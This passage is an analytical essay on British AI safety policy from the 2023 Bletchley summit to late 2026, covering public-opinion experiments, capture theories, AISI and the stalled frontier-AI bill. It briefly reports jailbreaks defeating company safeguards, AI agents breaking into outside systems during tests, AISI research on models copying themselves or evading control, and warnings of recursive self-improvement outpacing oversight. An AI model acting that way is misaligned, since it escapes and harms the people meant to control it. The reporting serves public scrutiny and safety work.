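The distraction argument is partly a claim about psychology. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested that claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024: the first with 3,000 Americans, the second with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third with 4,800 Americans.

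The researchers divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and their opening passages, about either the existential risks, the immediate risks or the benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the passages from real news items in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Everyone then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, or how large their impact would be, although not every study used all three measures.

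Reading headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's views of immediate harm. The adjusted P value indicates how easily chance could produce such a result, corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

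| Rating of immediate harm | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause it | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause it | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause it | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Its likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Its likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Its impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
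| Its impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If frightening headlines distracted people, the changes should be negative. Only one is, and it narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The third study, which was larger, did not reproduce it, and people in every group of that study thought immediate harm more likely than catastrophe.

The paper's title slightly overstates its findings. The one negative result came from the only study with British participants, and the published figure combines them with the Americans. The study that failed to reproduce it had only American participants, so the experiments don't rule out a small effect in Britain. By 2024 the participants, including those who read no headlines, had also lived through a year of warnings about extinction, so the researchers could only measure the effect of a few more.

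The larger problem is that survey participants can worry about two things without giving anything up. Someone who rates bias eight out of ten can give extinction an eight as well. But a minister planning a two-day summit has a fixed number of sessions, and a taskforce with a few dozen researchers cannot test for everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise.

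In the experiments, alarming news apparently did not make voters stop caring about bias or jobs. This makes it less likely that such news gave ministers less reason to act on those issues by changing public opinion.

### What officials might have done instead

There is some direct evidence of where officials put their attention. They had left bias and misinformation out of the summit's main subjects, and the taskforce's earliest known contract was for cyber tests. In October, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was putting diplomatic effort into getting other governments to acknowledge the danger of a catastrophe.

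Officials defended these choices by appealing to urgency. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that companies might soon release models many times more powerful than existing ones, with abilities that even the builders found hard to predict. Ian Hogarth's "sequencing challenge" was much the same answer. He did not tell the Lords when bias or employment would get the same effort as national security, and without a date the answer is unconvincing.

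It is harder to find anything the government gave up for the sake of existential risk. The white paper had left bias and unfair decisions to existing regulators in March, before the public warnings began. The taskforce money that moved towards catastrophic risk came from a plan for growth, not from a budget for protecting workers. Without the extinction warnings, there would probably have been no summit, or one about investment.

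The charge of distraction is strongest when applied to how ministers and senior officials spent their time in the autumn of 2023. The closure of the data ethics board in those same weeks also removed one of the places where officials regularly heard about other harms. No evidence has emerged that ministers dropped any protection for workers or citizens because they were busy with extinction risk.

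Amba Kak, the executive director of the AI Now Institute, thought that the summit's scope had widened late to include nearer-term risks. She welcomed this, and read the declaration as recognising that nearer-term and longer-term risks were connected. If she is right about the timing, the critics or other governments had drawn some attention back to nearer-term risks before the summit began.

"Immediate harm" also means different things to different critics. A House of Lords committee later called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the near-term dangers the committee listed were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are closer to the taskforce's programme than to the TUC's letter. The same article says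 that neither camp gives enough thought to people in poorer countries, and mentions misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predated large language models.

### AlgorithmWatch's second attempt

Two years after the summit, AlgorithmWatch took a more conciliatory tone. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote that they took long-term risks seriously and that people working on present and future harms could in theory learn from each other. They also described AI companies' tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers as justified. Such tests were a good part of the British taskforce's work.

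They objected to longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the far future should dominate our decisions. Its supporters often multiply the probability of an outcome by its value. Suppose that extinction would prevent a trillion future lives. A policy that reduced the risk by one in a million would then count as saving a million lives, more than almost any reform of welfare or policing could save. Loi and colleagues argued that probabilities of this kind are personal judgements, unlike the measured frequencies of coin tosses. They added that the method treats rights as one more quantity to be outweighed and neglects longer chains of events, in which human rights abuses weaken democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any large threat.

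They concluded that real dialogue would remain impossible for as long as such frameworks dominated, so the conciliation had its limits.

The criticism fits the British documents of 2023 rather poorly, though it is reasonable to make of some philosophers. Officials made no calculations about trillions of future people. Sunak argued that the danger was unlikely but serious enough to prepare for, as governments do with floods and pandemics, and the Government Office for Science warned against neglecting present risks for the sake of unpredictable ones. The criticism would apply only if longtermist reasoning had shaped the choice of subject before any official wrote it down, which is a claim about who had influence with the government.

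### Two theories of capture

Kak told Perrigo that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation", and that if companies set the tone, even new regulation would end up entrenching them. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, saw the choice of Bletchley as part of a government effort to get close to the American AI industry. Their theory is that companies that make money from AI want rules that suit them.

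Loi and colleagues were more worried about a well-funded worldview. They wrote that Open Philanthropy had put $336 million into AI safety research and had paid for a fellow in 2022 in the office of the American senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators chosen to lead the Senate's work on AI. They did not show that the fellow changed anything Heinrich did. The British evidence consists mainly of The Citizens' claims about grants to particular advisers.

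People often combine the two theories, as The Citizens did, because EA donors made their money in technology and AI companies employ people who share the donors' fears. But AI companies and donors worried about extinction want different things when someone proposes stopping a training run.

| Decision | If companies had captured policy | If the AI risk worldview had captured it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
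| Subject of the summit | Opportunities, or distant risks that cost little to discuss | Misuse and loss of control | Misuse and loss of control, with social harm added |
| Limits on training | None | A pause, a cap or a duty to prove safety | None |
| Licences for frontier models | Possibly, if only large firms could afford them | Yes | None |
| Access to model weights | Refused | Granted | Officials asked and the companies refused |
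| Testing | Voluntary | Compulsory, with power to stop a release | Voluntary |
| Open models | Companies disagree | Restrictions on dangerous ones | No restrictions |

The AI risk worldview explains the first row well but the rest badly. Company capture better explains the rows on limits, weights and testing. A third explanation, that ministers wanted growth and disliked regulation, fits most of the same rows without requiring capture, and is supported by the fact that the white paper came first.

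The request for weights is the most useful case, because officials wanted something that the companies did not want to give. The government was not fully captured, or it would not have asked, but it dropped the request more readily than it would have if the safety testers had had the upper hand. The episode shows that the government depended on the companies, because it could test only what they chose to let it test. Such dependence can have the same results as capture even when every official is acting in good faith.

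The worldview theory can be partly defended, because people worried about catastrophe did not all want limits in 2023. ARC Evals had helped to develop the voluntary scaling policies that Control AI campaigned against, so perhaps the moderates had captured the government and the radicals had lost. That would fit the government's emphasis on testing, but not its refusal of licences, which researchers at GovAI, among the most moderate of these groups, had discussed and helped to propose. The more the theory is narrowed to measures that ministers and companies also wanted, the harder it is to distinguish capture from its absence.

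Swoboda and colleagues had a general reply to the claim that companies benefit from fear. They argued that tobacco and energy firms spent decades playing down the dangers of their products, and that a company takes a considerable risk of regulation when it tells politicians its product might kill everyone. They also mentioned whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI's restrictive agreements stopped employees from taking safety concerns to regulators, which would be strange behaviour for a firm that wanted more alarm. But a company can warn of future dangers in its own words and still prefer its staff not to discuss current ones. In Britain, the companies that warned of extinction also faced only voluntary tests.

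Sunak's later work for Anthropic adds little to the case. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* says that he met the company once while in office, at the roundtable in May 2023, apart from any encounters at large events. It found no suggestion that he had made decisions in expectation of the job. That finding concerns favours in exchange for a salary, which is much cruder than what Kak was describing.

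### Critics who thought the danger exaggerated

Another group of critics agreed that the government worried too much about extinction, but they were afraid of losing the benefits of AI. More than 1,300 people signed an open letter from the BCS, the British professional body for computing, saying that AI was "not an existential threat to humanity" and would be a force for good if people made the right decisions. They still wanted professional standards, a code of conduct and "fully resourced regulation", and were closer to the TUC than to Sunak on regulation.

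Some of these critics ran AI companies, which complicates the claim that the industry was promoting fears of doom. Aidan Gomez of Cohere, which was on the guest list, criticised the summit's focus on existential risk and preferred to discuss immediate, tangible problems. Nick Clegg of Meta made a similar argument in 2024. Meta released its models openly and had reason to fear rules against doing so. The distraction argument can also serve a company's interests, so critics who judge extinction warnings by who profits from them should apply the same test to dismissals of those warnings.

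Mustafa Suleyman of Inflection AI told reporters at Bletchley there was no evidence that models the size of GPT-4 posed "any significant catastrophic harms, let alone any existential harms", but that it was sensible to ask about models a thousand times larger.

Open models were the most practical point of dispute. Supporters of restrictions said that powerful models were too dangerous to release openly. Their opponents replied that secrecy would leave a few profit-driven companies in control, and that outside researchers could make models safer if they could study them. At the government's consultation events, some participants predicted that most uses of AI in practice would rely on open models and that Britain could gain an advantage by developing them. At the Fringe, GitHub and OpenUK, which promotes open technology, held a discussion of the benefits and risks of open models, according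 to OpenUK's *AI Fringe* (2023).

The delegates at Bletchley did not settle whether AI should be open or closed. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Perrigo that the summit had not allowed enough discussion of the details. In the discussions she joined, people agreed that the choice was not simply between open and closed, but still disagreed about what the alternative should be.

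Donelan answered people who feared for innovation by arguing that failing to "grip these risks" would slow the adoption of AI, just as frightening people would. Yoshua Bengio, who had agreed to lead the international report on the science, promised to "present the very latest evidence". Both the BCS and the AI risk organisations could accept a review of the evidence in principle, although Bengio had signed the extinction statement and the BCS's signatories had publicly denied its premise.

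## What outlasted the Sunak government

Rishi Sunak lost the July 2024 general election to Labour. If his AI safety policy had depended on him and the people he listened to, it should have faded under Keir Starmer, who had played no part in it. Andy Burnham then replaced Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. This section follows AISI, the scientific report promised at Bletchley, and the law that Sunak declined to introduce and Labour promised through both changes of prime minister.

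Survival is imperfect evidence, because a public body with staff and a budget often outlives the ministers who created it, whether or not their successors care about its purpose. Several of Sunak's contacts remained close to government after he left. By November 2026, Henry de Zoete, who had brought the AI companies' warnings to Downing Street before the 2023 meeting, was director of the AI Security Institute, according to its website. Ian Hogarth was still its chair, and Jade Leung, who had been the prime minister's AI adviser, was its vice-chair. Matt Clifford, who had helped negotiate the summit's agenda, was talking to Starmer about AI by the autumn of 2024, Dunn reports.

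The election removed Sunak but left most of his circle in place. If the agenda lasted, this could be because new ministers found it convincing or because the same people were still there to argue for it.

### AISI from its launch to 2026

AISI took over the taskforce's work in November 2023. About two months before the election, Hogarth said in the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024) that AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, with Leung as chief technology officer. It planned to open an office in San Francisco and had released Inspect, a free software library for testing AI models. Its first published test results, for models already available to the public, showed that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules, could defeat the companies' safeguards.

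Hogarth reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on testing models before release, though he mentioned only one frontier model that AISI had tested this way. According to Computer Weekly, the Commons science committee was concerned by Politico reports that AISI could not get early access to some developers' models, despite the voluntary agreement at Bletchley.

Labour kept AISI and enlarged it. By November 2026 its technical staff had roughly tripled to more than 100, and it had priority access to public computing power worth over £1.5 billion. Its budget was £66 million a year, whereas the £100 million of 2023 was an initial sum. The American equivalent gets about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

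More money did not make Britain's access to the models more secure. That access had depended only on the companies' goodwill in 2023, but by 2026 it also depended on Washington's. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reported that President Trump's administration had blocked testing bodies outside the United States from using frontier models. On 12 October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI had resumed testing such models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This followed work with the developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

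Parliament had its own difficulties with access. AISI's leaders say they designed it like a start-up inside government to make it agile, but almost three years after its launch, MPs were struggling to question the people who ran it. On 7 September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked to meet AISI almost two months earlier. The reply had only just arrived, and it offered a date when MPs would be away.

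### What the change of name dropped

The Safety Institute became the Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told Parliament in a written statement that the new name better reflected the priorities on which the staff had "always focused" (Kyle 2025, *Monday 24th February 2025*). He listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office. He said the institute's work did not centre on free speech or on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", which his department dealt with elsewhere.

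The word "always" is hard to reconcile with what officials said in 2023. Just before the Bletchley summit, they promised that AISI would look at social harms, including bias and disinformation, and the taskforce had also recruited people to study them. Bias may never have been a large part of the programme, but by dropping it Kyle withdrew one of the few concessions that the summit's critics had won.

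Kyle may have had an American audience in mind when he mentioned free speech. President Trump had taken office less than four weeks before the name change and had revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day. Kyle did not give this as a reason. He presented the change as part of the government's plans for growth and national security, and said Britain could not create wealth from AI without reducing its risks.

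The AI risk organisations' main concern survived the change. In the same statement, Kyle warned that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. In November 2026, AISI's website still listed research on alignment, human control of AI systems, and whether models could copy themselves or evade control. ARC Evals had helped bring the question of self-copying into the government's programme in 2023.

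This is better evidence of lasting influence than AISI's survival as an organisation. A government interested only in conventional security could have kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks and dropped the rest. By 2026, however, loss of control had become a practical security problem. OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during tests, so a security official with no connection to the AI risk organisations would have had good reason to study autonomy.

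AISI also continued some research on society, studying how AI might influence people's views and how society could become more resilient as the technology spread. Both subjects fit a security programme more easily than biased hiring software does.

### The international scientific report

The "State of the Science" report promised at Bletchley was published in interim form as the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI in May 2024, before the second summit in Seoul. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, and representatives of 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations took part. AISI staff organised the work.

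The report describes the risks of general-purpose AI, assesses technical methods for measuring and reducing them, and identifies where scientists disagree. Hogarth compared it to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments.

The final version came out under a Labour government as the International AI Safety Report. Kyle sent it to the chair of the Commons science committee on 29 January 2025, in a letter that began with the government's plan to speed up growth through AI (Kyle, 2025). Two weeks later he removed "safety" from AISI's name. A new edition of the report followed in 2026.

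The report probably lasted because it was easy for governments to support. They didn't have to accept a limit on AI or even agree with the report's conclusions, and Britain gained some standing by hosting the staff. The report also made it easier for ministers to express concern about loss of control. In his statement on AISI's new name, Kyle attributed the warning about the models themselves to Bengio's report. Sunak had relied on a one-sentence statement from a campaigning non-profit for a similar purpose. Bengio had signed that statement, but Kyle could cite him as the leader of a review involving 30 countries.

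### Labour's promise of a law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". This went well beyond Sunak's policy and offered the AI risk organisations something he had refused them. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then began drafting a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cited media reports suggesting that the bill would make the companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers.

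The plan seemed to be on course in January 2025. The government agreed with a Commons committee that AI needed its own legislation and said it would "shortly" consult on its proposals, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). It also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. That month, Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that in a "purely voluntary regime" it was hard to avoid depending on good relations with the companies.

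By December 2025 there was still no bill. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) attributed this to "competing priorities" and called for AISI to become the regulator and enforce a ban on superintelligence.

In 2026 ministers returned to the language of Sunak's white paper. In a written answer of 28 April, *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan (2026) said that "the vast majority of AI systems" should be regulated at the point of use. Three weeks later an MP asked what the government would do to move beyond voluntary agreements. The minister cited existing rules on the use of AI and new powers over chatbots (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). On 4 June a minister repeated the point-of-use argument in the House of Lords while describing a different bill, which would let businesses test new products in a controlled environment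 (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 4th June 2026*, 2026).

At Labour's conference that autumn, Narayan went further and claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (Breese 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). He said that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He was therefore not going to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

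John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said that Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains a model in Britain on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, which is different from being forbidden to train. The argument also leaves out the main problem, which is that most of the leading models come from American and Chinese companies, and people in Britain can use them wherever they were trained.

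Ministers were thus still not legislating, but for different reasons. Sunak had said that nobody understood the technology well enough to write laws for it. That argument was harder to make by 2026, when AISI had spent three years studying frontier models. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie acknowledged that the case for Labour's 2024 promise had relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities, but argued that systems powerful enough to need regulation had now arrived.

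In his 12 October speech about AISI's tests, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and told companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that he had announced no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

The most detailed parliamentary criticism came on 18 November, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). This was the committee that had complained about AISI in September, under a new name. It praised AISI's research but found that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI. Voluntary cooperation, it warned, did not guarantee access to models before release, the disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagreed about safety. The ten gaps it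 identified included:

- no legal power to require access to a model
- no independent checks on companies' safety claims
- no compulsory reporting of incidents
- no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment

Before the Bletchley summit, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had asked for compulsory audits and reporting. A cross-party committee with a Labour chair now supported similar measures, partly because it thought they would help growth. It argued that the public would not adopt AI without trusting it, and that Britain could earn money by selling expertise in AI testing. Even so, ministers had not produced a bill by the end of November.

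### Hassabis in the cabinet room

Demis Hassabis, who had briefed Sunak on existential risk, spoke to Starmer's cabinet in November 2024. Dunn reports that Patrick Vallance, then science minister, introduced Hassabis, who described AI as a solution for government rather than a problem. He said it would help the economy grow and take over much of the civil service's administrative work.

The ministers had been in office only a few months and were facing budget cuts. Simon Case, then head of the civil service, recalled them thinking that this was "the thing that could deliver". Kyle later spoke of savings worth £45 billion. No one at the meeting discussed what it would take to achieve such savings. Clifford had warned months earlier that the government would have to tear up and rebuild parts of the state to use AI, which would be "hard and painful".

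Dunn dates the Starmer government's commitment to AI from this meeting. That may give one presentation too much credit, because Starmer was already talking privately with Hassabis and with Tony Blair, whose institute had published its own estimate of the savings. But Hassabis evidently kept his access when the government changed. He may well have believed both that AI was dangerous and that it could improve public services. The company benefited from being able to speak to each government about the subject that most interested that government.

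The AI risk organisations had more success in Parliament than with Starmer's ministers. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians supported a Control AI campaign for stricter rules, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*. They included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Zac Goldsmith, a former environment minister. Control AI's backers included Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of CSER. In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* noted that the bill had no government backing and that such bills rarely become law.

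Backbenchers and peers can embarrass a government, but they seldom control what it puts before Parliament. The companies had more useful access, because their leaders could speak to the prime minister directly and had investment to offer. A technology lobbyist told Dunn that meaningful regulation was a distant prospect and guessed that only about 30 parliamentarians really understood AI. On this evidence, the companies kept their access better than the campaigners did. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the campaigners, since a chief executive's visit to Downing Street is more likely to make the news than a conversation between an official and a think tank.

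### Burnham's change of mind

AI risk seemed to matter little to Burnham when he took office. On 24 July 2026, in the press release *AI to power change at the heart of government*, his government announced an AI Taskforce, chaired by Vallance, to transform public services and promote growth. Ministers cited the Covid vaccine taskforce as a model, as their predecessors had in April 2023. In AI policy, "taskforce" again meant roughly what it had before Sunak and Hogarth turned towards frontier risks.

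AISI remained a separate body. The government said responsibility for it would move to a new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, but at the end of November AISI's website still listed it as part of DSIT. Leung was also a security adviser to Vallance's taskforce.

On 29 November AISI's directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They were most concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. In passages quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they wrote that the prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months". They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control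 them.

Burnham read this conclusion to a committee of MPs the next day. He called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain led the G20 in 2027, with human control as its central principle. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) also announced that he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI. He had spoken to Hassabis and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that weekend and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. These were the three men who had met Sunak in May 2023. The announcement did not mention a conversation with any AI risk organisation.

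This time, however, the warning Burnham quoted came from public officials rather than from a non-profit and the companies. Although the agenda had faded at the top of government for a while, AISI had kept people working on it, and they could write to the prime minister when circumstances changed. It was not fully independent of the earlier circle, since de Zoete had helped bring the companies' fears to Downing Street.

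The week before, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, thought it had taken both the attack and the letter to get Burnham "truly exercised" about AI. The attack appeared to involve people misusing AI, whereas the letter was mainly about people losing control of it. A prime minister could respond to both by spending more on security.

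Burnham's government provided £500 million in its Budget for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The only bill Burnham's office named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would tighten the rules for essential services such as energy and water, extend them to data centres, and require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Ministers were considering adding a requirement to report AI incidents, but Polo had warned in October that this might apply only to the organisations attacked, not to the AI companies. At the end of November 2026 Burnham was still asking those companies to be transparent and offering to have AISI test their models.
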